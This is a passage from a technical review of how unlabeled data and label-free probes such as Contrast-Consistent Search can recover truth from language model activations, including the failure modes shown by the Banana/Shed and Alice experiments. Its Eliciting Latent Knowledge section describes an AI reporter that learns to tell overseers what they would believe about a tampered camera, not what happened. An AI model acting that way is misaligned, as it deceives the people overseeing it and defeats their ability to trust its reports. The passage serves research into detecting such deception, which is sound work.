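The weight is hard to choose. Effects can be dense because $g$ is flat or because the causes were already dense, and we can't tell which from unlabeled effects alone. In the example, a weight above 1 would make even the anticausal predictions worse than straight lines. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest using the weight that would have worked best on earlier predictions, but finding that weight requires labels.

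The proof covers only noiseless, increasing relationships between two numbers. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) say in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* that later work has proved the asymmetry for a class of parametric models too.

### Published results sorted by causal direction

To test their hypothesis, Schölkopf and colleagues reanalyzed three published comparisons of supervised and semi-supervised methods. They classified each dataset by whether its features seemed to be causes of the label or effects of it (anticausal). They grouped datasets in which a hidden factor influences both the features and the label with the anticausal ones, since unlabeled data may help there too.

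| Comparison | Causal datasets | Anticausal or confounded datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 classification datasets, 11 semi-supervised methods, 100 labels | No significant gain on the only one | Gains on most |
| 26 classification datasets, self-training with six classifiers | No significant gain on any of three | Gains on several |
| 31 regression datasets | Usually little gain on nine (p = 0.65) | Lower error on all seven (p = 0.016) |

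The results fit the hypothesis, but the samples are small. The p-value of 0.016 reflects only that all seven datasets improved, and it is the lowest this test can give for that many. The two classification comparisons include only four causal datasets in total, too few to show that unlabeled data is generally useless for causal tasks. The categories were also subjective, and many datasets were too unclear to categorize.

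In a larger study of language tasks, *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) treated whatever people produced first as the cause. Parsing is a causal task by this definition, because linguists annotate sentences that already exist. Predicting the sentiment of a review is anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion comes before the text.

Unlabeled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 points across 55 published results on causal tasks, compared with 1.70 points across 50 results on anticausal tasks (p = 0.011). But results varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 4.23 points for causal tasks and 2.05 points for anticausal tasks. If the gains are normally distributed, about a third of the causal results exceed the anticausal average, and unlabeled data reduced performance in about a fifth of the anticausal results.

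Most of the causal tasks also have complicated outputs, such as summaries and parse trees, while typical anticausal tasks require choosing from a few categories. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias may have affected their sample, and that the amount of research on each task may have exaggerated the difference.

They avoided some of these problems with an experiment on simple codes. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then added random noise to either the English or the encrypted version. The noisy version counted as the effect. They measured performance with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an output matches a reference text. Unlabeled data raised the score by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the two setups when the model predicted the effect from the cause, and by 38 points in both setups when it predicted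 the cause from the effect. Part of this gap may come from the design, because predicting the effect meant predicting text that contained random noise, which more data can't make predictable.

The principle also implies that labeling rules in causal tasks should stay the same when the inputs change. Jin and colleagues found some support for this in studies that adapted a model to a new kind of text using a few labeled examples of that text. Performance improved by 5.2 points on average in 22 causal cases and 1.3 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023).

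### Inputs that mix causes and effects

Many inputs contain both causes and effects of the label. A medical record, for example, may list a patient's age and diet alongside the results of blood tests. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, worked out what unlabeled data can contribute in such cases. If $x_C$ stands for the causes and $x_E$ for the effects, the joint distribution splits into three independent mechanisms:

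$$p(x_C, y, x_E) = p(x_C)\,p(y \mid x_C)\,p(x_E \mid x_C, y).$$

By the principle of independent causal mechanisms, $p(x_C)$ contains no information about the other two factors, which together determine the labeling rule. Any useful information must therefore be in $p(x_E \mid x_C)$, the distribution of effects among examples with the same causes. In an anticausal task, where none of the features are causes, this distribution is $p(x)$. Unlabeled data contains no useful information about the labeling rule if none of the features are effects.

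This suggests assuming that points in the same cluster of effects $x_E$ given causes $x_C$ share a label (the conditional cluster assumption). In one of the paper's examples, each label has its own straight line relating effects to causes. The points $(-4, -2)$ and $(4, 2)$ are far apart but lie on the same line, so they share a label. Methods that look for low-density boundaries instead split the data at the gap around $x_C = 0$, which gives an error of almost 50%.

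Von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed two kinds of algorithm. One fits a model of $p(y \mid x_C)$ and $p(x_E \mid x_C, y)$ using EM. The other, conditional self-learning, fits a function for each label that predicts effects from causes. It then repeatedly finds the unlabeled point that best fits one of these functions, gives it the corresponding label, and updates the function. They compared both with standard methods over 100 random draws of 200 unlabeled points and either 10 labels (artificial data) or 20 labels (medical data). The table shows average accuracy in percent:

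| Dataset | Logistic regression, labels only | Causal model, labels only | Causal model, EM with unlabeled data | Conditional self-learning | Standard low-density method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, linear | 96.8 | 96.8 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 86.5 |
| Artificial, curved | 82.3 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 92.3 | 87.8 |
| Artificial, several dimensions | 94.5 | 94.9 | 98.7 | 96.1 | 82.2 |
| Diabetes | 62.6 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 60.2 |
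| Heart disease | 52.6 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 71.9 | 74.6 |

On the artificial data, EM improved the causal model every time, but the data came from the kind of model that the causal model assumes. The medical results are less clear. For diabetes, much of the gain over logistic regression came from the causal model itself, before it used any unlabeled data. For heart disease, EM made the model worse, and the standard method, which ignores causal structure, was the most accurate.

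### When the premises fail

The principle of independent causal mechanisms is an assumption that nobody can check exactly in its general form. Under a common definition, two distributions are independent if the shortest description of both together is no shorter than their separate shortest descriptions combined, but no program can compute these lengths in general. Jin and colleagues used language and translation models to estimate them for six sets of translated sentences. In five sets, describing the original text and then the translation took less information than the reverse order, as the principle predicts. For English originals with Spanish translations, the total was 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 in the reverse order. The exception was French originals with English translations.

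Independence can also fail for predictable reasons. Jin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who adapts questions to the students who will answer them. The distribution of questions then contains information about how students answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that mechanisms may have evolved together, or a hidden factor may influence both the inputs and how they lead to labels.

Assuming a connection between the input distribution and the mechanism where none exists can mislead a learner. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (Geiger and Kern, 2025) examines this problem from a Bayesian perspective. In its example, inputs have an unknown mean $\mu$, and the mechanism adds noise with an unknown mean $\theta$ to each input. The learner starts with standard normal priors on $\mu$ and $\theta$, with a correlation of 0.75 between them. If it learns from unlimited unlabeled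 inputs that $\mu = 1$, its best guess for $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.75 and its uncertainty about $\theta$ shrinks by a third, even though it has seen no labels.

Geiger and Kern prove that this change comes entirely from the prior. Once $\mu$ is known, further unlabeled inputs don't change beliefs about $\theta$. They also ran simulations in which $\mu$ and $\theta$ were independent. A learner whose prior correlated the two needed more labels to learn $\theta$, and unlabeled inputs slowed it further. Unlabeled inputs did not affect a learner whose prior treated them as independent. A label-free method also assumes a connection between $p(x)$ and the labels, so its confidence after seeing a million activations may come from that assumption rather than the data.

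Even when independence holds, $p(x)$ can show which errors would be most frequent if the model class doesn't contain the true rule. Suppose medium-length solutions are correct, while short and long ones are incorrect. A classifier with a single length threshold must misclassify at least one group. If it accepts everything above the threshold, it can get the short and medium solutions right but not the long ones. If it accepts everything below, it can get the medium and long solutions right but not the short ones. A few labels may reveal the true rule, but not how common each group is. If unlabeled data shows that 40% of solutions are long and 10% are short, the classifier should accept everything below a threshold, for an error of 10% instead of 40%.

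Geiger and Kern point out that unlabeled examples can also help indirectly when inputs are complicated, by improving the features a model learns. Better features can make the labeling rule easier to learn from labels. This may explain some of the small gains on causal language tasks.

### Three readings of truth

None of these papers applies the argument to truth in language models. The following extension is analysis, not a published result.

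In many test sets for truth probes, someone decided whether each statement would be true or false before writing it. For example, researchers may take a list of facts and make a false version of each by swapping in a wrong name. The label then causes the text, and the text causes the activation, so predicting the label from the activation is an anticausal task, and unlabeled activations may help. However, any clusters in the activations will partly reflect how the researchers made the false statements. Swapped names tend to produce odd combinations of words, which a subtly wrong proof written in good faith may not contain.

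In other cases, someone judges the text after it is written, as when referees read a manuscript, so the text causes the label. The principle of independent causal mechanisms implies that a large collection of ungraded manuscripts shouldn't contain any information about how referees judge them. Jin and colleagues describe the same reversal for labels that record what a writer intended. The task is anticausal if writers state their intention before writing, and causal if other people infer it from the finished text.

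But authors often write with their judges in mind. A model trained on a grader's scores will produce solutions that suit the grader, so even its ungraded solutions contain information about what the grader accepts. This violates independence and could make unlabeled data useful for a causal task, but the data would help predict the grader's verdicts, not whether solutions are correct.

Facts can also influence both the text a model learns from and the truth of the statements it reads later. Paris is in France, which makes the statement "Paris is in France" true and has also led people to write many documents that say or imply it. The weights of a model trained on these documents depend on the fact, and therefore its activations do too. Schölkopf and colleagues expect that unlabeled data may help when inputs and labels have a common cause like this.

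This common-cause reading seems the most accurate for the activations of a finished model. If a country moved its capital tomorrow, some statements about the capital would change truth value, but a model trained last year would produce the same activations for them. Changing the activations wouldn't move the capital either. Truth and activations are connected only through the text of the statement and the facts that shaped the training data.

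To make this more precise, let $t$ be a statement, $w$ the model's weights and $F$ the facts. The activation and the label are then

$$x = a(t, w), \qquad y = v(t, F).$$

If the weights $w$ are random, they contain no information about $F$, the facts that determine whether a statement is true. The activations still depend on the statement, but the process that produces them is independent of $F$. Training makes $w$ depend on $F$, so the process that produces the activations shares information with the process that determines truth. Using a trained model's activations as inputs instead of raw text introduces this dependence, which is a reason to expect the distribution of activations to contain information about truth even when people label the statements afterwards.

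The connection between truth and activations should be strongest for facts that people have often written about. For a new theorem, no training document contains the answer, but the model may have learned the rules of valid reasoning that determine whether a proof is correct. Its activations could then reflect the proof's correctness, though only as far as the model can follow the steps.

Activations also depend on features unrelated to truth, such as a proof's subject. When Moore and colleagues extend the causal argument to more general settings, they include such features, which influence the effects of a label but not the label itself. The conditional cluster assumption suggests looking for clusters separately among algebra proofs and geometry proofs, so that researchers don't mistake a difference in subject for a difference in correctness. But researchers have to know which features to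 hold fixed, and any they miss can still produce misleading clusters.

### How training produces truth encodings

The common-cause reading doesn't explain why a model would represent truth itself, rather than just many separate facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that recognizes a false statement can better predict the text that follows it. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

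They tested this idea on artificial texts that contain two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In a fraction $\rho$ of the texts, both attributes are correct, and in the rest, both are random. If a model knows which kind of text it is reading, it can predict the second attribute better, by an amount that approaches

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits as the number of possible attributes grows. This is 1 bit if half of the texts are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

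Even this small incentive was enough to make a one-layer transformer represent true and false texts differently. With $\rho = 0.99$, the model memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training, but a linear probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less certain of the second attribute in false texts.

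Ravfogel and colleagues also explain how the network does this. It effectively compares the attribute in the text with the one it learned in training. If they match, parts of the activation cancel out and the vector becomes shorter. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which amplifies what remains in the shorter ones. This makes the next prediction more confident after a true statement and gives the probe a direction that separates true texts from false ones.

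Larger models show some of the same behavior. When two false sentences preceded a question about a fact, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it had after two true ones. In Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, both memory for facts and the separation between true and false contexts improved during training:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUROC |
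|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

However, the separation developed gradually across many layers, and rescaling didn't seem to cause it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth encoding. Their evidence that false statements occur together in real text is also indirect. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events that both certainly hadn't happened were about twice as common as chance would predict, but an article can truthfully report that something didn't happen.

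A text's reliability is a hidden cause of the statements in it. Pretraining on plain text can therefore involve an anticausal task, inferring reliability from statements, which the model learns without labels. But in the artificial texts, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. If most documents repeated the same misconception, a model that learned this way would encode it as true.

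In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured how much probability the models gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random, but 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule, so in that case it showed no preference for correct solutions.

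Models don't always favor consistent errors over correct solutions. Under a different false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in each problem, the correct solution's share was 55.6%. But in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, that share fell from about 55% to 43% when the models could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. Krestnikov measured the models' predictions, not their activations, and all of these models are tiny by current standards.

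More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the examples in the prompt are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then has to judge surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and common misconceptions. A model that relies on what sounds true does badly on this test. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking what sounds true, rather than improving steadily.

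These results suggest that the type of error matters in long solutions. An isolated sign error resembles the random errors that Krestnikov's largest model on that task partly filtered out. A false lemma that many papers repeat is more like a consistent false rule, and a proof that relies on it may well fall among the correct ones in the unlabeled activations.

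## Telling truth apart from other features

Pretraining encourages a model to represent truth, but also to represent a text's subject, how plausible it sounds and what its author believes. A label-free method has to pick out truth from these. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this with logic in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a question, so a feature that tracks truth must take opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair. They expected few other features in a language model to meet this condition.

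### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a linear probe without labels:

1. Build a contrast pair for each question, record the activations $\phi_i^+$ and $\phi_i^-$, and subtract the averages $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ (normalization).
2. Turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true, using the same weights $w$ and constant $b$ for both copies:

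$$p_i^{\pm} = \sigma\big(w\cdot(\phi_i^{\pm}-\mu^{\pm})+b\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

3. Adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average over all pairs of

$$\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2.$$

4. Answer each question with the average of $p_i^+$ and $1-p_i^-$, where a value above 0.5 means "Yes".

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe trained on this term alone could minimize it by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The second term, the confidence loss, rewards definite answers, as entropy minimization does, but without the first term a probe could minimize it by labeling every statement false. The sum approaches zero only if one copy in each pair gets a probability near 1 and the other gets a probability near 0.

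Like other label-free methods, CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever orientation was more accurate, but they also suggested a way to identify the "true" end without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so the statement that both are true must be false. The side where the probe puts this combined statement is therefore the false side. This works only if the model can evaluate such combinations.

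Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with six language models, all released by 2021. They left one model out of the averages because its training included most of the test tasks. On average, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were 67.2% correct.

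When a series of absurd answers preceded each question, the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS was still 83.8% accurate. This suggested that CCS could recover correct answers from a model even when its output is wrong. However, Burns and colleagues found that a series of correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than from imitation of false answers.

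CCS often needed little data, sometimes only a single contrast pair, so it was probably finding a feature that the model already represented clearly. Principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences between paired activations reached 70.1% accuracy without using the logical condition.

### Every yes-or-no feature is consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logical condition doesn't single out truth. Let $h(q_i)$ be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take a probe with outputs $p_i^+ = h(q_i)$ and $p_i^- = 1-h(q_i)$. Substituting these into the loss gives

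$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0+0.$$

The second term is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. No loss can be lower, so the probe is optimal. The probe's output for question $q_i$ is $\tfrac12[h+1-(1-h)] = h(q_i)$. A classifier that only counts letters can therefore achieve the lowest possible loss. A real probe's outputs never reach exactly 0 or 1, but they can get arbitrarily close.

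Farquhar and colleagues extended this to probes with any loss. For any probe, replacing $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ with $1-p_i^+$ and $1-p_i^-$ on any subset of questions changes the sign of the expression inside the consistency loss for those questions, so its square stays the same. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and the consistency loss is 0.01 both times.

The confidence loss needs a correction first. In its original form, it rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1, so in this example it would fall from 0.09 to 0.04. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and replaced the term with

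$$\min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-,\,1-p_i^+,\,1-p_i^-\}^2,$$

which is 0.04 in both cases. With this version, we can reverse the answers to any set of questions without changing the loss, and so turn any probe into a probe for any other feature. For the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, all $2^{722}$ possible ways of labeling them would have the same loss as the correct one.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

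The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does, using contrast pairs made from movie reviews, with one copy of each review labeled "positive" and the other "negative". They added the word "Banana" to the end of both copies for half the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. They took the activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

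CCS, PCA and a standard clustering method all classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and clustering mostly separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews instead. CCS gave mixed results over 50 runs that differed only in their starting weights, and in a substantial number of runs it separated the Banana and Shed reviews perfectly.

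Both copies of a review end in the same word, so a direction that only detected "Banana" would give both the same score and fail the consistency test. The probes must have found a direction for a combination that few people would have thought to list as an alternative to truth, with "positive" plus "Banana" and "negative" plus "Shed" at one end.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times to produce a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the methods may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's opinion,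 rather than finding a representation of her beliefs.

In another test, Alice gave no opinion on the question itself, but the examples in the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about texts on companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers for companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and clustering still gave mostly correct answers.

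A probe trained on true labels worked well in all of these experiments. The activations still contained the right answer, but another feature was often more salient.

### What determines the feature a probe finds

One reply to the theorems is that an optimal probe may be impossible to learn or may not be linear. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and conclude that the outcome depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a method to one solution over others that fit the data equally well. For CCS, this includes the restriction to linear probes, the training algorithm, the prompt and the language model.

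Normalization rules out the trivial solution in which a probe confidently labels every "Yes" copy true and every "No" copy false. It makes the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations each average to zero, so the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$ of the probe's outputs average to $b$ for both groups. The trivial solution would require $b$ to be positive and negative at once. A linear CCS probe therefore can't mark all of its training solutions as correct, even when they all are.

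A linear probe with 4,096 weights can split the 722 manuscripts in almost any way, so requiring linearity rules out few other labelings when data is this scarce. With tens of thousands of manuscripts, most arbitrary labelings would no longer fit. But the probe could still fit other features that the model represents linearly, and these may include what a referee would believe.

Among the features that remain, training favors salient ones. Early on, a probe can reduce the confidence loss fastest by weighting the directions in which the two copies of a question differ most. PCA also finds such directions, which may be why Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

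The prompt affects which features are salient. Farquhar and colleagues also tested label-free methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla's activations, the methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers. A researcher without labels wouldn't know which prompt worked better.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the direction depends on the prompt for probes that detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, then took the difference between the average activations for each of the 36 pairings. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings.

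Ying and colleagues found that truth directions with a low cosine similarity can still make similar predictions. In Noël's study, however, changing the wording changed the conclusions as well as the directions. Across four models of different sizes, the correlation between model size and the probe's score was 0.94 with one wording, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Noël didn't test truth probes, but notes that researchers also build truth directions from differences between average activations.

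### Eight candidates and 51 labels

Burns proposed listing all the features that behave like truth and then identifying the right one. Burns expected the list to be short, but Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be long, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

With correct labels, the length of the list matters surprisingly little. Suppose a researcher has eight candidate classifiers, one of which is always right. A candidate that is wrong on more than 10% of solutions matches a randomly chosen correct label with probability below 0.9, and matches $n$ of them with probability below $0.9^n$, which is less than $e^{-0.1n}$. The probability that any such candidate matches all $n$ labels is therefore less than $8e^{-0.1n}$. This is at most 5% when

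$$n \ge \frac{1}{0.1}\left(\ln 8+\ln 20\right)\approx 51.$$

With 51 labels, the researcher can be 95% confident that any candidate that fits them all has an error of at most 10%. First Proof's reviewers could supply 50 labels in one meeting. Doubling the number of candidates adds only seven labels to the requirement. Not knowing the sign of each direction also adds seven, because each direction then counts as two candidates. A list of a million candidates would take 169 labels.

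Balcan and Blum, in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, provide a general framework for this division of work, in which unlabeled data shortens the list and labels choose from what remains. The researcher first defines a compatibility score $\chi(h,x)$ between 0 and 1 for how well classifier $h$ satisfies the assumed link at input $x$. For low-density separation, the score could be 1 if $x$ is far from the boundary and 0 otherwise. For contrast pairs, it could be 1 if $h$ gives the two copies opposite answers. The unlabeled error rate,

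$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{unl}}(h)=1-\mathbb{E}[\chi(h,x)],$$

measures how badly $h$ violates the assumption, and anyone can estimate it without labels.

Let $H$ be a finite class of classifiers and $H_\epsilon$ the subset with an unlabeled error rate of at most $\epsilon$. If the true classifier is in $H$ and fully compatible, Balcan and Blum prove that it is enough to have

$$m=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)\ \text{unlabeled inputs and}\quad n=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H_\epsilon|+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)\ \text{labels}.$$

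Suppose the class contains a million classifiers, and all but eight violate the assumption on more than 10% of inputs. About 175 unlabeled inputs are then enough to find the eight, and 58 labels are enough to choose among them. The second stage would need only 51 labels if it could use the full permitted failure rate of 5%, but half of that rate is reserved in the theorem for the unlabeled stage.

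How many labels unlabeled data saves depends on how many classifiers the assumption rules out. Balcan and Blum give the example of inputs spread evenly through a ball, where every boundary is about equally compatible, so looking for clusters doesn't help. Negation consistency has the same weakness if the class contains every possible labeling of the questions. The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues imply that all of these labelings are fully compatible, so unlabeled data rules none of them out. Reducing the number of candidates requires restricting the class, for example to linear probes, or using a stricter compatibility score.

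The calculation also assumes that one candidate is perfect. If all eight make some mistakes, a standard bound requires about 1,150 labels to choose, with 95% confidence, one whose error rate is within ten percentage points of the best. If none of the eight tracks correctness, the labels can only show that all of them are poor.

### When human errors match a rival feature

Labels can identify the right candidate only if they don't systematically favor another. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false image. The system must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly,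 but people watching it see only a diamond.

Developers could train an additional part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter could be a direct translator, which would reveal the theft, or a human simulator, which would give the answer people reach from the video. Both have the same loss if people label the training videos without mistakes, but if people make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

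For long solutions, the corresponding candidates are whether a solution is correct and whether a referee would believe it is. Suppose the two differ on 10% of solutions, all of which contain errors too subtle for referees to notice. The referees' labels always match the belief feature. The correctness feature matches the labels on 51 random solutions only if none of those solutions is in that 10%, which has a probability of $0.9^{51}$, or about 0.5%. With 500 labels, the chance is practically zero, so more labels make the researcher more certain that the belief feature is the right one, when it isn't.

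Referees could instead decline to judge any solution that might fool them. If they did this perfectly, truth and what a referee would believe would both match every label, so no number of labels could tell them apart. Unlabeled data wouldn't help either, because both features satisfy negation consistency.

Random errors do much less damage. If referees misjudged a random 10% of all solutions, the correctness feature would disagree with 10% of their labels and the belief feature with 18%. With enough labels, we could therefore identify the correctness feature. The referees are right 90% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from their overall accuracy whether the labels are safe to use.

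Correctness fits people's labels better than the belief feature does if they correctly label most of the solutions on which the two features disagree. If they mislabel most of these solutions, the belief feature fits better. This can happen even when referees are 99% accurate overall, if all of their mistakes match the belief feature.

One proposed response is to vary how much the evaluator can detect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* conditions a model on different levels of oversight during training, then asks it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This gives the model evidence about how judgments change when the evaluator has better information, but the model still has to extrapolate correctly to a level of oversight that has no labels.

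### Labeling the questions on which candidates disagree

A correct label eliminates at least one remaining candidate if the candidates disagree on the question, and none if they all agree. Narrowing down eight candidates therefore takes at most seven labels on questions where the remaining candidates disagree, or three if each question splits them evenly, compared with 51 labels on random questions. The chosen labels also eliminate every candidate that disagrees with the right one on any available question.

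Unlabeled data saves more labels when the candidate features rarely disagree. If two features differ on 1% of solutions, a researcher needs 299 random labels to be 95% sure of including at least one such solution. The researcher can instead run both probes on a few hundred unlabeled solutions and label one on which they differ. The unlabeled data helps find that solution, even though it contains no evidence about which feature is right.

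This is the idea behind CAL, an algorithm that Cohn and colleagues published in 1994, which requests labels only where the remaining classifiers disagree. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studies when choosing inputs to label in a similar way is enough to learn a linear classifier. A learner that labels random inputs generally needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to reach an error of $\epsilon$. A learner that chooses inputs from an unlabeled pool sometimes needs only a number proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. In the second case, reducing the error from 10% to 0.1% takes about 3 times as many labels instead of 100 times as many.

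For boundaries through the origin, Sharma proves a guarantee close to this under two conditions on the directions in which inputs lie. No flat surface through the origin may contain a positive share of the inputs, and for every direction, inputs must be able to occur near it or its opposite. If either condition fails, a learner may need on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels even with unlimited unlabeled data. Even if both hold, the amount of unlabeled data needed can be enormous, and for Sharma's general method it grows exponentially with the dimension. Choosing among a short list of candidates is much easier than learning an unknown boundary in thousands of dimensions.

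Sharma's guarantees require correct labels, and getting them is the main obstacle for hard solutions. The referee is wrong about every solution where their belief differs from the truth, so using their labels for those solutions would eliminate the right candidate. The labels have to come from a better source, such as a Lean proof, the outcome of an experiment, or an error that someone discovered later. Such labels are hard to get, so it makes sense to use them on the few solutions that separate the candidates. Each label deserves careful checking, because a single wrong one can permanently eliminate the right candidate.

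### Stress tests with more realistic data

Most tests of label-free methods use conditions that favor them. Truth is the most salient feature, about half of the examples are true, and every question has a definite answer. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests that remove these conditions one at a time:

| Condition removed | Task | Llama 3.1 model |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is the most salient feature | Choose between two solutions to a school math problem, with an irrelevant cue added | 8B |
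| Truth is the most salient feature | Judge political statements or news comments that vary in several ways | 8B |
| Balanced training data | Judge math solutions after training on 0% to 100% correct ones | 8B |
| Balanced training data | Detect malicious computer commands after training on 50%, 99% or 100% safe ones | 8B and 70B |
| Every question has an answer | Judge math solutions mixed with political opinions | 70B |

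The experiments compared prompting methods, which ask the model directly, with probes on its activations. One prompting method, bootstrapping, repeatedly puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as examples. The label-free probes used CCS and PCA. An easy-to-hard probe was trained on labeled number comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another, and then applied to the harder task. Prompts and probes given the true labels showed how much better a method could do.

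Canavan and colleagues also tried two possible improvements. The first was a hybrid probe, trained to minimize both the CCS loss on the hard task and the supervised loss on the easy one. The second was to combine 128 or 256 probes in an ensemble, either by giving more weight to those that did well on the easy questions or by reversing any probe that disagreed with most of the others.

The most damaging cue in the math problems was a sentence saying that a professor had arrived at one of the two solutions, chosen at random. It lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model. Alice's opinion had a similar effect on CCS, but the professor's opinion also affected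 prompting and probes trained on easy labels.

Stating the desired feature in the prompt often didn't help. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that tracked the comments' toxicity about as closely as their explicitness, or more closely.

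In the tests with unbalanced data, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the math solutions in the training data were correct, as we would expect if normalization removes whatever all the examples have in common. But they did as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, since normalization should remove the same information in both cases.

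Detecting malicious commands is closer to a real safety problem, because most of the available examples are harmless. Each example was a sequence of ten steps, and the malicious ones ended by running dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70B model, while no other method exceeded 0.75. The probe was trained only on number comparisons, so the share of malicious examples couldn't affect it. With the 8B model, the probe reached only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

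An artifact in the data makes these numbers harder to interpret. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences, but no steps in any of the malicious ones. A classifier that detected only this difference would have an AUROC of 0.79. The easy-to-hard probe's 0.87 is higher, but some of its success could still come from detecting the weaker model's writing. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues also report that methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

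For questions without an answer, they mixed math solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give the math solutions scores near the extremes and the opinions scores in the middle. To measure this, they divided the variance of the scores into parts. If $G$ stands for the math scores, $P$ for the political scores and $X$ for an equal mixture of both, the relative confidence is

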